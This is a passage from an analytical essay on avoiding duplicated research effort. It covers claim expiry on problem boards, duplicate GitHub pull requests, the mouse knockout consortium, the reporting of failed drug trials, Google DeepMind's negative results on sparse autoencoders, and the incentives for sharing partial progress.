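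A newcomer with the same method adds nothing if the claimant is still working. Three months after the claim, there is a 0.57 chance that the claimant has stopped. With the 30 percent chance of success from the earlier example, the newcomer's attempt is then worth 0.57 × 0.30, or about 0.17 expected solutions. Joining makes sense only if the problem is worth at least 1.75 times as much as an untouched one. At five months the threshold drops to 1.25 times. A reader can't calculate this from an undated claim, though an email to the claimant may establish within a day whether they are still working.

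### How soon a claim should lapse

Exclusive claims need an expiry date because some claimants disappear. Take one hundred projects, each with an exclusive claim, and again let 40 percent of claimants give up at once without telling anyone. When a claim lapses, someone else takes the project immediately, with the same 40 percent chance of giving up. The average number of people who give up before someone stays is

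$$0.4+0.4^2+0.4^3+\dots=\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.67.$$

Each abandoned claim leaves the project idle until the claim expires, so the average idle time is about two thirds of the expiry period. The table gives the results over two years.

| Claims lapse after | Average months idle per project | Projects idle for the full two years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.7 | 0 |
| Six months | 3.9 | 3 |
| Never | 9.6 | 40 |

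Most of the gain comes from having any expiry date at all. Shortening the limit from six months to one saves a further 3.2 months per project, but it makes people who are still working more likely to lose their claims. Suppose a project takes three months and a busy claimant overlooks one monthly reminder in ten. With reminders after the first and second months, 19 percent of working claimants would lose their claim before finishing (1 − 0.9²), and someone else might start the same project, whereas none would lose it with a six-month limit. A reasonable compromise is to send reminders early but release the claim only after several have gone unanswered, or after about as long as the project should take.

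The table also overstates the harm from idle time if people have other good projects to choose from. Someone who finds a problem taken and moves to one worth 90 percent as much loses a tenth of the value of their work. Strict expiry matters most on short lists and for problems much more important than the alternatives.

The 40 percent figure is only an assumption, and the few available counts measure different things. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) cites an industry estimate that 8 percent of pull requests go to waste and never get merged. That estimate covers only people who had already written some code, so it leaves out those who claimed an issue and did nothing.

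Drupal contributors discussed automatically releasing issues after 30 days without activity by the assignee. The person who proposed this checked the queue of beginner issues for claims that had been quiet for at least four weeks. She found only 11 whose assignees had not worked on them, and about as many that were waiting for a review. She concluded that the problem might be smaller than she had thought. Another contributor disagreed, having noticed that people did not take up issues that were already assigned. Automatic release would also have bothered the most active members, one of whom had six pages of assigned issues, with five of those pages more than a month old.

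### Duplicates that open-source projects still produce

The best data on duplicated work in open source come from *Redundancy, Context, and Preference* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which studied 26 popular GitHub projects. It found that 3,619 of their 333,200 pull requests, or 1.1 percent, belonged to a group of duplicates. The study identified duplicates from reviewers' comments, so it missed any that no reviewer had pointed out. It also reports that *What the Fork* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner) found an average of 3.4 percent and a maximum of 51 percent across projects.

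Li and colleagues sorted 2,022 pairs of duplicates by timing. In 1,924 pairs (95 percent), the second contributor began after the first had submitted a pull request, so the finished code was already there to find. In the other 98, the work overlapped in time, and a claim would have been the only public warning.

Li and colleagues had to estimate when each person began from the date of the first saved change. People start work before they save anything, so some pairs that appear consecutive may have overlapped. The error is probably small, because the gap was about a day or longer in three quarters of the consecutive pairs and the typical duplicate was a minor fix. The median group of duplicates involved only 16 lines of redundant code.

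Claims would be more useful if the work took longer. In three quarters of the consecutive pairs, the second contributor started less than 53 days after the first pull request. If each contribution had taken three months, most of the second contributors would have started while the first were still working and had no finished code to show. Research projects are more like three-month contributions than 16-line fixes, so the low share of parallel duplicates on GitHub is a poor guide to how useful claims would be in research.

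Many contributors hadn't checked for similar pull requests. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 45 percent did so only occasionally or never. Searching was also hard, because the titles in about half of the duplicate pairs shared less than a quarter of their words. In one test, GitHub's search engine listed the earlier request on the seventh page of results. In the PROSPERO study, by contrast, most respondents had seen a similar review and gone ahead. But Li and colleagues had removed 330 pairs that looked deliberate, so their data don't measure how often GitHub contributors do the same.

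Developers can duplicate work when nobody claims an issue or when they miss a claim. Two developers fixed the same problem in React, a tool for building web pages, because neither had claimed it. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one developer had written "We are working on this" under an issue, but another noticed the comment only after finishing her own version. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) found that newcomers were often confused about who was working on an issue, especially in popular projects.

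Missing claims are common too. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025) found that about 20 percent of issues had an assignee in the scientific software it covered, and *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* (2023) found about 30 percent in runtime systems, the programs that run other software. A missing assignee is therefore weak evidence that nobody is working on an issue. In the runtime study, issues with assignees were more likely to be closed, but this may be because maintainers assign issues that someone is ready to fix.

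It is still uncertain how much claiming reduces duplication. According to Li and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found weak evidence that people who discuss or claim an issue before submitting code are less likely to duplicate work. That correlation could arise because careful contributors both claim issues and search for earlier work.

Software could do some of the searching. *Detecting Duplicate Effort in GitHub Contributions* describes a language-processing model that compares the titles and descriptions of issues and pull requests. The model found 90.5 percent of the duplicates in a test on 15 projects. In a project with thousands of old contributions, it would also need a very low rate of false matches, or people would soon ignore the warnings.

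### Dividing up the mouse genome

Large biology consortia divide work among a few laboratories instead of many volunteers. A knockout mouse lacks a working copy of one gene, so researchers can use it to learn what the gene does. In 2007 the International Knockout Mouse Consortium set out to create mutations in nearly every protein-coding gene in the mouse, using embryonic stem cells that laboratories could later grow into mice. The consortium's founding members were four programmes in Europe and North America. Bradley, Anastassiadis and colleagues (2012) write in *The mammalian gene function resource* that one aim was to "largely avoid duplication of effort".

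The consortium used two methods, which allows a rough comparison. In gene targeting, scientists choose a gene and design a mutation for it, so laboratories can divide a list of genes between them. In gene trapping, they insert DNA at random places and then find out which genes it hit, so they cannot choose genes in advance. The table adds up the genes that each production team had mutated by February 2012 and shows how far this total exceeds the number of different genes. The last column estimates what the surplus would be if each team had drawn its genes at random from 20,000.

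| Method | Sum of the teams' totals | Different genes | Surplus | Surplus with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene targeting | 16,936 | 13,840 | 3,096 (18%) | 4,348 (26%) |
| Gene trapping | 17,399 | 11,539 | 5,860 (34%) | 4,181 (24%) |

The targeting teams overlapped about 29 percent less than they would have by chance. That probably understates the effect of coordination, because laboratories choosing for themselves would have concentrated on the best-known genes. Trapping produced more overlap than expected by chance, presumably because the inserted DNA lands in some genes more easily than others.

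Some of the surplus was useful because the teams made different kinds of mutation, including some that researchers can switch on in a single tissue. A spare set of cells also helps if the first fails to produce mice that pass on the mutation. The 3,096 surplus entries are therefore an upper limit on wasteful duplication between the targeting teams.

A successor, the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, turns the cells into mice and studies them. *The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Web Portal* (Koscielny, Yaikhom and colleagues, 2013) describes its system, which is a true claims board. Each production centre registers the genes it has selected in a shared database called iMITS, which flags any conflict with another centre's plans. The consortium's website immediately shows which mice the centres intend to make and which they have made. Outside researchers can sign up for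 an email when a gene's status changes. A log of the conflicts and the centres' responses would give a direct count of duplicates avoided, which is very hard to get for most other tools.

The mouse centres have two advantages over GitHub volunteers. Every gene has a standard identifier, so a computer can match two claims exactly without comparing descriptions. The centres also share the goal of completing the list, so they have little reason to hide their plans. The US programme that assigned proteins to structural biology laboratories had the same advantages, but most alignment projects have neither.

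### Boards for alignment research

In September 2025, 18 of the first 98 problems on the sign-up sheet for Nanda's list had a claim. Nine of these claims dated from 2023, five from 2024 and three from 2025, and one had no date. The newest was from May 2025. Nobody had removed the 14 claims from 2023 and 2024, even though they were all about a year old or more.

The sheet cannot show how many claimants finished. Nine of the 18 claimed problems also had an entry in the column for existing work, but in at least two cases the result came from someone other than the claimant. Some people may also have finished a project without updating the sheet.

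A volunteer later built a second board, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has the same title as the later paper by Sharkey and his co-authors. The new board had better filters and a "Help Wanted" column, and it was easier to use, but it split the claims between two places. It listed seven claims on the same 98 problems, and three of those claims did not appear on the original sheet. One problem, about training a single model on several arithmetic tasks, had a claim from November 2023 on the original sheet and a different person's claim from January 2024 on the new board. Neither board showed both claims, though the two people may have known about each other or planned different experiments.

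People could also claim more than they were likely to finish. One person claimed five problems on the second board within three weeks. That does little harm if readers treat claims as expressions of interest, but it would block four other people if the claims were exclusive.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own project ideas about a year and a half after Nanda's list. It wrote that interest in the older list had declined partly because many of the problems no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier of the field. Removing idle claims would not have fixed this, since the problems themselves needed replacing.

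Apart Research, a non-profit that runs short AI safety research events, tried a more ambitious board. Its launch post, *AI Safety Ideas*, describes a website where people could add research ideas and explore other people's. At launch, the site lacked some features of a claims board. Apart planned to let users contact others interested in the same idea, and report whether a project was finished, who did it and what they found. It also planned to pay bounties for results and to publish a study of the projects that came out of the site.

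The risks listed in the launch post include low use and people working on others' agendas instead of developing their own views. There appears to be no public count of how many ideas users claimed or finished, and it is unclear whether Apart still maintains the site in 2026. A later description of Apart Research's work centres on a 48-hour hackathon, followed by a studio of four to six weeks and a fellowship of four to six months. Participants have to produce results to advance, so people who stop working drop out without anyone having to chase them.

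Other mentoring programmes limit claims in a similar way. In SPAR and AI Safety Camp, mentors or project leaders publish proposals and people apply to join the projects. MATS places its participants with individual mentors. Once a programme has chosen a team, the project has named people and an end date, so an idle claim can last only until the programme finishes. Selection also prevents two teams in the same programme from unknowingly taking the same listed project. SPAR and MATS can still run near-identical projects at the same time, and there appears to be no public count of how often this happens.

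### Whether posting an idea gives it away

Some researchers hesitate to post ideas on a board because a rival could take them. The usual reply is that a group with more ideas than it can pursue loses little by publishing the extra ones, unless it hoped to return to them. Apollo's interpretability team, for example, had thought of more projects than it could carry out, so it listed the remaining ideas for anyone who wanted them.

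The sign-up sheet offers some support for this view. By September 2025, more than two and a half years after Nanda began posting the problems, about 70 of the first 98 had neither a claim nor any listed work. Other people were slow to take these ideas even when he invited them to, though the sheet misses anyone who worked on a problem without recording it. Nanda also chose to give these problems away, so they are weaker evidence about the ideas researchers most want to keep for themselves.

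When a group publicly claims a project it means to pursue, rivals can learn what to work on, although the claim may also deter them or attract collaborators. Groups can reduce the risk by describing the question in enough detail for others to recognise an overlap while keeping the method private. If the description is too vague, it protects the idea but others can't use it to avoid repeating the work.

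Ideas may also become more valuable as AI agents make them easier to carry out. Since the Erdős website became crowded, researchers who post or claim a well-specified problem there can no longer assume that it will stay open for years.

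## Sharing failed results

When a project on a board fails, the person who claimed it often stops updating its entry. The next person to consider the idea cannot tell whether the first ran out of time or found that the idea does not work. Unless somebody reports the failure, one team after another can spend months on the same unworkable idea.

### Why failures stay private

Researchers often don't write up failed experiments or submit them to a journal. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments run through one American programme. Researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the experiments that found no effect, and published only about a fifth. They published about 60 percent of the experiments with strong results and left almost none unwritten. Writing a paper takes weeks, and a researcher who expects little credit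 for it will usually start something new instead.

Companies have another reason not to report failures, because a rival that does not know about a failure may spend years repeating it. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues studied Phase 2 trials, which are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Between 2010 and 2016, companies reported 85 percent of successful Phase 2 trials within two years of completion, but only 60 percent of unsuccessful ones.

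Many projects also have no clear moment of failure. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, tracked drug projects for up to eight years after they entered Phase 2. Companies officially ended 37 percent and moved 20 percent to the next phase. They did neither with the other 43 percent, and kept listing some of those as active long after work had stopped. These failures could go unreported without anyone deciding to hide them, because the companies never officially ended the projects.

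### What a useful report contains

Reporting only that an idea was tried and failed can mislead as much as it helps, because readers can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the team carried it out badly. For example, Krieger cites a study of 142 projects at the drug company AstraZeneca, in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials were related to the drug's intended biological target. The rest came from side effects elsewhere in the body. A failure related to the target is a warning to everyone working on that target, whereas a different drug for the same target might avoid the other kind of failure.

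To see how much this distinction matters, suppose an idea has a 50 percent chance of being right, and any one team has a 60 percent chance of carrying it out properly. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the figure in the earlier examples. Suppose also that a project is worth doing only if its chance of success is at least 20 percent.

| What the second team learns about the first | Second team's chance of success | Best choice |
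|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | Go ahead |
| It failed, with no reason given | 17% | Stop |
| It carried out the idea properly, and the idea was wrong | 0% | Stop |
| It made a mistake, so the idea is still untested | 30% | Go ahead |

With these numbers, 57 percent of failures come from poor execution. More than half the time, therefore, a bare announcement of failure would lead the second team to drop a project worth pursuing.

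The report also needs enough detail for readers to judge how far the failure applies to their own plans. A report on a drug trial needs the dose, the patients and the outcome the trial measured. A report on a computing experiment needs the model, the data, the settings the team tried and the simpler method it used for comparison. A team should also state how large an effect it could have detected. An experiment with twenty people in each group will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the idea.

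Few teams can be certain why they failed, but they can describe what they did to find out. If a team repeated the experiment with better data and got the same result, readers have a reason to think the idea was at fault. A team that ran the experiment only once should say so.

### What companies do when a rival fails

Drug development provides unusually good evidence on whether people act on others' failures. Companies announce when they stop a project, and commercial databases record each drug's target disease and biological mechanism. Krieger used these records to follow 10,639 projects in Phase 2 between 1997 and 2014. He compared projects whose rival had failed in the previous six months with projects of the same age, in the same disease group, that had seen no such failure.

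| What the failed drug had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies stopped |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No detectable change |

Companies reacted to a rival's failure mainly when they could learn something about their own technology from it. A rival's exit also leaves more of the market to the remaining companies, which should encourage them to continue. Krieger found this effect only where few companies were competing to treat a disease.

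In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug, which acted on the same enzyme, and cited Incyte's result as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a similar drug that it had gained through a $1.25 billion acquisition. In these cases, all four steps from information to a changed plan succeeded with little delay.

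Such responses are still uncommon. The average project in Krieger's data had a 1.2 percent chance of stopping in any quarter. Doubling that rate for six months would raise the chance of stopping from about 2.4 to 5 percent, so about nineteen in twenty companies would continue even after the most relevant kind of failure, in which a rival's project targeted the same disease with the same mechanism. Only about a tenth of the projects ever had a rival fail in this way. Krieger estimates that without learning from rivals' failures, companies would have spent 3.7 percent more time on Phase 2 trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

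Krieger found no rise in stopped projects during the nine months before a rival's announcement, and the response to the closest failures came almost entirely in the six months after it. This timing makes it less likely that similar drugs were failing at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other, though it cannot rule that out for every project.

A report of a failure is most useful to people who have not yet learned much from their own work, which is a reason to publish it quickly. Companies with drugs in Phase 3, the larger trials that usually come before approval, already had their own evidence and showed no reaction when a similar drug failed in Phase 2.

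### The 2007 law on trial results

Krieger studied failures that companies had chosen or been obliged to announce, often in a sentence or two. A 2007 US law went further by requiring sponsors of many trials to report detailed results as well as register their plans. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*, sponsors had to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completing a trial or risk a penalty of $10,000 a day.

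Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, examined whether companies stopped more projects once they could read each other's results. Their data cover 6,537 drug projects from 2002 to 2012, with one record per project per year (24,608 records). They counted a project as stopped if the company announced this or if there had been no news of the project for several years. The results were similar when they counted only announcements.

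After the law, the chance that a company would suspend a project in a given year rose by 4.7 percentage points, allowing for differences between projects and companies. This is a large change, since the average over the whole period was 11 percent a year. But the figure only compares the periods before and after the law, and the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 gave companies another reason to cut projects.

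Hsu and colleagues therefore looked for diseases where the law should have made less difference. Medical journals had required researchers to register their trials since 2005, and academics need journal papers more than companies do, so Hsu and colleagues reasoned that academic trials were already fairly open by 2007. The law would add little to what companies could learn about diseases with many academic trials, but much more where companies ran nearly all the trials. Comparing the change in suspensions across these diseases gives a difference-in-differences estimate, with the academic-heavy diseases as the less affected group.

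Suspensions rose more where companies ran a larger share of the trials. A company share 20 percentage points higher, which is the typical variation in the data, was associated with an extra rise of about half a percentage point in the yearly chance of suspension, or 4.9 percent of the 11 percent average. It was also associated with a 6.5 percent fall in the number of new Phase 2 and Phase 3 projects.

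The journals' rule covered only the registration of plans, not the publication of results, which weakens the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues found that before 2017, companies had reported 68 percent of their Phase 2 trials within two years, while other sponsors had reported only about 20 percent. If academic trials were less open than company trials, researchers studying the diseases in the comparison group may not have been better informed before 2007. However, UCLA Anderson Review describes companies as less likely to disclose than public institutions.

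It is also unclear how many failures the 2007 law exposed. Hsu and colleagues treat it as covering both successful and unsuccessful trials, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, it did not require results for drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved, which would exempt most failures. Enforcement was also weak, and in the years after the law took effect, sponsors reported only 39.5 percent of trials within a year. Companies may have learned from the results that were reported, but the law was a poor test of requiring everyone to publish failures.

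### Stopped projects and avoided duplicates

Even if the law caused the extra suspensions, not all of them prevented duplicated work. A company that reads about a rival's failure may drop a drug that would have worked, as in the example where the second team did not know why the first had failed. A company short of money may also drop a project because it cannot afford to continue once the prospects worsen even slightly. Hsu and colleagues found a larger response among companies that had trouble raising funds.

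After the law, some companies became more likely to suspend a project when a rival with a weak record succeeded in moving its drug to the next phase. This may avoid duplicated effort if the two drugs are very similar, but if they work differently, patients lose an option that might have suited some of them better.

Other results fit the idea that companies were learning. Before the law, a company became less likely to stop its own projects after rivals suspended projects for the same disease, perhaps because it expected less competition. After the law, this relationship weakened or reversed. The change occurred mainly among companies that had advanced few drugs in the previous three years, and they responded mostly to failures at companies with better records. A company with little evidence of its own has the most to learn, and a capable company's failure is less likely to result from poor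 execution.

The fall in new projects suggests that companies did not simply move the money and staff to other drugs. However, Hsu and colleagues found that companies' research spending became more closely related to their investment opportunities, as measured by market value.

Hsu and colleagues also tried to estimate the law's effect on health. Drugs that companies began developing after the law had 49 percent fewer reports of serious harm per year, allowing for how long they had been on the market. But healthy years of life improved less for the diseases where drug projects slowed most. They roughly estimate a gain of 10.2 million healthy years from safer drugs and a loss of 7.6 million from fewer projects. These figures are based on the leading causes of ill health in only two years, 2000 and 2016, and many other things affected those diseases in between. Hsu and colleagues leave open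 whether the law improved health overall.

### The 2017 rule and slower trials

A stricter rule took effect in January 2017. It required reporting of results from the trials it covered even if the FDA had not approved the drug, so it applied to failures too. Cunningham and colleagues compared company trials before and after the change.

| Company trials | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
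| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Successful Phase 2 trials reported within two years | 85% | 92% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the same drug within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
| Active sites two years into a Phase 2 cancer trial | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

The rule increased reporting. For the first year after a trial ended, companies reported at about the same rate as before the rule. Reporting rose above the earlier rate at the one-year deadline, when companies suddenly reported many unsuccessful results.

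Cunningham and colleagues interpret the slower trials as a sign that companies were waiting to learn from each other. A company that expects a rival's results soon can recruit patients at fewer hospitals, spend less and decide later whether to expand. Consistent with this, companies completed cancer trials more slowly when many trials of related drugs had finished but not yet reported results. This pattern appeared only from 2017, when companies could expect those results to become public.

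Krieger, by contrast, had assumed that companies would not wait for others' results because their patents were running out. His data end in 2014, so both accounts could be right for the periods they cover. Companies have more reason to wait when a rule guarantees that results will be reported.

The 200-day increase comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it could reflect anything else that slowed company trials from 2017. Cunningham and colleagues checked several alternative explanations. The slowdown remained when they excluded everything after March 2020, which rules out the COVID-19 pandemic as the cause. Trials by other sponsors slowed little or not at all, even though their two-year reporting rate tripled to about 60 percent. This suggests that the paperwork did not cause the slowdown, but it does not rule out a rise in costs that affected only companies, or a shift towards drugs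 that take longer to test. The slowdown also began in 2015 and 2016, after the government had announced the rule but before it applied. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, or an earlier trend may have continued.

A company could also have slowed its trial to keep its own results private for longer, since the reporting deadline runs from the end of the trial. The rule would still have caused this slowdown, but not through companies learning from their rivals.

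Menghan Wang, who also studied the 2017 rule, found 11.5 percent more new trials. This increase and the slowdown could both be true, because the two studies measure different things. The rule may have led companies to start more trials but run each one more slowly and take longer to follow up a given drug. Neither study counts how many trials repeated another company's work, so the effect on duplication remains unmeasured.

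### When waiting pays

Cunningham and colleagues use a model with two companies to explain why disclosure might cause delay. Each company can run a trial now or wait one period. Suppose a trial costs 2 and has a 0.3 probability of success, which earns a prize of 10. The companies are not competing for customers, so both can earn the full prize. A trial now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. Earnings next period are worth only 0.9 times as much.

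The two drugs may share a mechanism. With some probability their outcomes are tied, so both succeed or both fail, and otherwise they are independent. Suppose one company starts and the other waits to see the result.

| Chance that outcomes are tied | Value of a trial after the rival succeeds | Value of a trial after the rival fails | What the waiting company does after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
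| 0.8 | 0.86 × 10 − 2 = 6.6 | 0.06 × 10 − 2 = −1.4 | Gives up |
| 0.1 | 0.37 × 10 − 2 = 1.7 | 0.27 × 10 − 2 = 0.7 | Goes ahead anyway |

When the outcomes are probably tied, seeing the rival's result is worth a lot. The waiting company runs a trial only after a success, which happens 30 percent of the time, so its expected gain is 0.3 × 6.6 = 1.98. If the rival keeps its result private, the waiting company runs the trial without knowing, which is worth 1. With a probability α that the rival discloses, waiting beats starting when

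$$0.9\,[\,1.98\,\alpha+1\,(1-\alpha)\,]>1,$$

which is true once α exceeds about 11 percent. Most trials already passed that level of disclosure before 2017, so on these numbers companies would have had reason to wait even under the old rules.

When the chance of tied outcomes is only 10 percent, the company gains nothing by waiting. It would run its trial whatever the rival's result, and waiting reduces the trial's value from 1 to 0.9. Even if disclosure is certain, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of tied outcomes exceeds about 39 percent. Teams that use different methods are less likely to have tied outcomes, so a community of such teams can share failures with less risk of delay.

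Some waiting is useful. If both companies start at once, they spend 4 and expect 0.6 successful drugs. If one waits to see the other's result, expected spending falls to 2.6 and expected successes fall only to 0.56, though almost half of those successes arrive a period later. Disclosure is supposed to produce this saving. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how much patients lose in the meantime, and Cunningham and colleagues show that full disclosure can be worse than partial disclosure when that loss is large.

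The greater danger is that both companies wait for each other. In one outcome of the model, each company decides at random whether to start because neither knows what the other will do. If their results are tied 80 percent of the time and disclosure is certain, each would start in the first period about 11 percent of the time. About 79 percent of the time, neither would start, leaving no result to learn from. A public claim could prevent this by settling who goes first.

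Scientists also compete for priority, which this version of the model leaves out. If a team that succeeds after its rival earns a smaller prize, while teams that start together still earn the full one, waiting becomes less attractive. When disclosure is certain and outcomes are tied 80 percent of the time, waiting is no longer worthwhile once coming second reduces the prize by more than about a third. Short projects make waiting more attractive because less is lost by delaying. If next period's earnings count for 0.99 instead of 0.9, and coming second carries no penalty, a 1 percent chance of disclosure is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

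### Journals and workshops for negative results

Most researchers are not legally required to report failures, so reformers have created venues for publishing them. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017 because, according to its publisher, other journals had become more willing to accept such papers. In machine learning, two workshop series began in 2020. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* invites papers about promising ideas that did not work as expected, and the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* does the same for natural language processing.

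These outlets remove the fear that no editor will accept the paper. They do less about the larger obstacle Franco and colleagues found, that researchers do not write the paper at all. Workshops probably help more than journals with this, because a short workshop paper takes less time than a journal article and still counts as a publication. There appears to be no published estimate of what share of failures reaches either kind of outlet, or of how many readers changed their plans.

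Publishing failures separately also makes them harder to find. Someone planning a project searches for the problem or the method, and may never look through a journal whose articles have only failed experiments in common. Mathematicians avoid this when they post unsuccessful AI searches under the relevant Erdős problem.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the paper whatever they find. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found in *An Excess of Positive Results* that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of ordinary papers but only 44 percent of registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often attempt when they doubt a result. Even so, the format gets failed results into ordinary journals, where people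 look for them. Its main drawback is the wait for reviewers before the work can begin, which is serious for a project that would take only a few weeks.

### Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders

In a prominent example from alignment research, a team reported disappointing results from its own main line of work. The work was on sparse autoencoders, the technique that made much of Nanda's problem list outdated. These networks rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise. In 2024, Google DeepMind released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

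In March 2025 the company's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team had tested the features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a model, and compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The team had hoped the features would do better on unfamiliar kinds of request, since a classifier built from real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

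The linear probe performed best and was nearly perfect, even on requests unlike those in its training data. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One that combined about twenty features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues then checked whether their execution was to blame. The autoencoders had been trained on general text, whereas the task involved conversations with users. Training them on conversations closed about half of the gap with the linear probe, which still performed better. Checks like this let readers judge whether a better version of the method might succeed.

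The team stopped giving priority to basic research on improving sparse autoencoders and turned to other approaches. It wrote that the field had probably invested too much in the method, but it did not tell everyone else to stop. It still considered the method a useful tool, for instance for spotting problems in a dataset. The team published the report as an informal research update, which took less work to write than a conference paper.

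Other results from the same period were similar. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers across more than a hundred datasets. The projects were not fully independent, because two members of the DeepMind team were co-authors, but they used different tasks. This makes it less likely that the harmful-intent test was an unlucky choice.

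The main reply from defenders of sparse autoencoders was that the test used them for the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples can train a classifier directly. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Defenders could accept the negative result and still limit it to known concepts because Smith and colleagues had described the task in detail.

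Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but more often as one tool among several. In its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to study how the model internally represented the suspicion that it was being tested. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. A team choosing a project today has good reason not to build another harmful-intent detector from these features if it has labelled examples, but much less reason to avoid using them to look for unexpected behaviour.

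Nobody appears to have counted the projects that researchers dropped or changed because of the report. One could estimate the effect by comparing the number of new papers proposing better sparse autoencoders before and after March 2025 with the trend for other interpretability methods. The estimate would be rough because the other negative results appeared at almost the same time and some researchers may already have been losing interest.

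## Sharing partial progress

Sharing partial progress means releasing each step of a project as soon as it is complete, whereas teams usually post a preprint or report a failure only after the project is over. A mathematician might post one lemma of a longer proof, or a programmer might post code that works but is still too slow. In the earlier example of two teams that start three months apart, a preprint saved the second team only three months of work. If the first team had shared every step, the second could have caught up at once, and the two would have risked duplicating only the step they were both working on.

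Open notebooks are the fullest form of sharing partial progress. A researcher posts the daily record of the work online, including failed attempts. The Human Genome Project came close to this with its data. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports that more than a thousand scientists in over 30 laboratories agreed to release DNA sequences within 24 hours of discovering them, and received stable funding in return. DNA sequences have a standard form, so other people can easily find, use and credit them. Notebook entries vary much more, and Boudreau and Lakhani argue that such variety makes it harder to give proper credit for partial results. Without guaranteed funding or credit, a researcher who is ahead of others may do better by not sharing.

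### Why a leader hides the first step

Suppose two equally able researchers, Ana and Ben, are working on a problem with two equally hard steps. Nobody can start step two without the solution to step one. The field awards 100 points of credit, split between the steps, and whoever first makes the solution to a step public gets the points for that step. Ana has just solved step one and Ben has not.

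If Ana shares her solution, she collects the points for step one and has an even chance of winning step two. If she hides it, she can work on step two while Ben is still on step one. Half the time, she finishes first and collects all 100 points. The other half, Ben solves step one, shares his solution and takes the credit. They then compete evenly for step two.

| Points for step one and step two | Ana shares at once | Ana hides step one |
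|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | 20 + 40 = 60 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 + 25 = 75 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 25 = 62.5 |

When a result takes two steps, a researcher benefits from hiding the first if the second earns more than twice as much credit. A field that gives most of the credit for a proof to whoever completes it therefore encourages researchers to hide the earlier steps.

Secrecy also slows the work down. If two researchers work on the same two-step problem, and each step takes either of them a random time averaging four months, they finish in an average of four months when they share their progress and five when they both hide it. The gap grows with the size of the group. Ten researchers working on a problem with ten steps, each averaging one month, would need about one month if they shared their progress and 5.7 months if they all hid it.

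### Rewards in proportion to difficulty

*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) extends this reasoning to any number of researchers and steps. It describes a project as a network of subtasks. A researcher can begin a subtask only after learning the solutions to all the subtasks it depends on. Each subtask carries a fixed reward for the first person to share its solution publicly. Researchers decide what to work on and when to reveal their findings.

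For subtasks in a single chain, Banerjee and colleagues prove that immediate sharing is each researcher's best choice, provided the others also share, if every earlier subtask *u* and later subtask *v* satisfy

$$\frac{R_u/d_u}{R_v/d_v}\ge\alpha.$$

Here *R* is the reward, *d* is the difficulty, measured by the average time a subtask takes, and α is the most able researcher's share of the group's total ability. Ana and Ben each have half the ability, so α is 0.5 and the reward for the later step can be up to twice the reward for the earlier one at the same difficulty. With ten equal researchers it can be up to ten times as large, because a researcher who hides step one has nine rivals who might solve it and claim the reward.

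If rewards are exactly proportional to difficulty, the left-hand side is 1. Since α is always less than 1, the condition holds even if whoever sets the rewards misjudges difficulty somewhat. The estimates can be wrong in either direction by up to a third for Ana and Ben and about 80 percent for ten equally able researchers, but only 11 percent if one researcher has four fifths of the total ability.

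The margin disappears when the network branches, so that several subtasks are open at once. An earlier subtask must then have at least as high a ratio of reward to difficulty as any later subtask that depends on it. Rewards exactly proportional to difficulty still work, but roughly proportional rewards are safe only if the errors favour the earlier subtasks.

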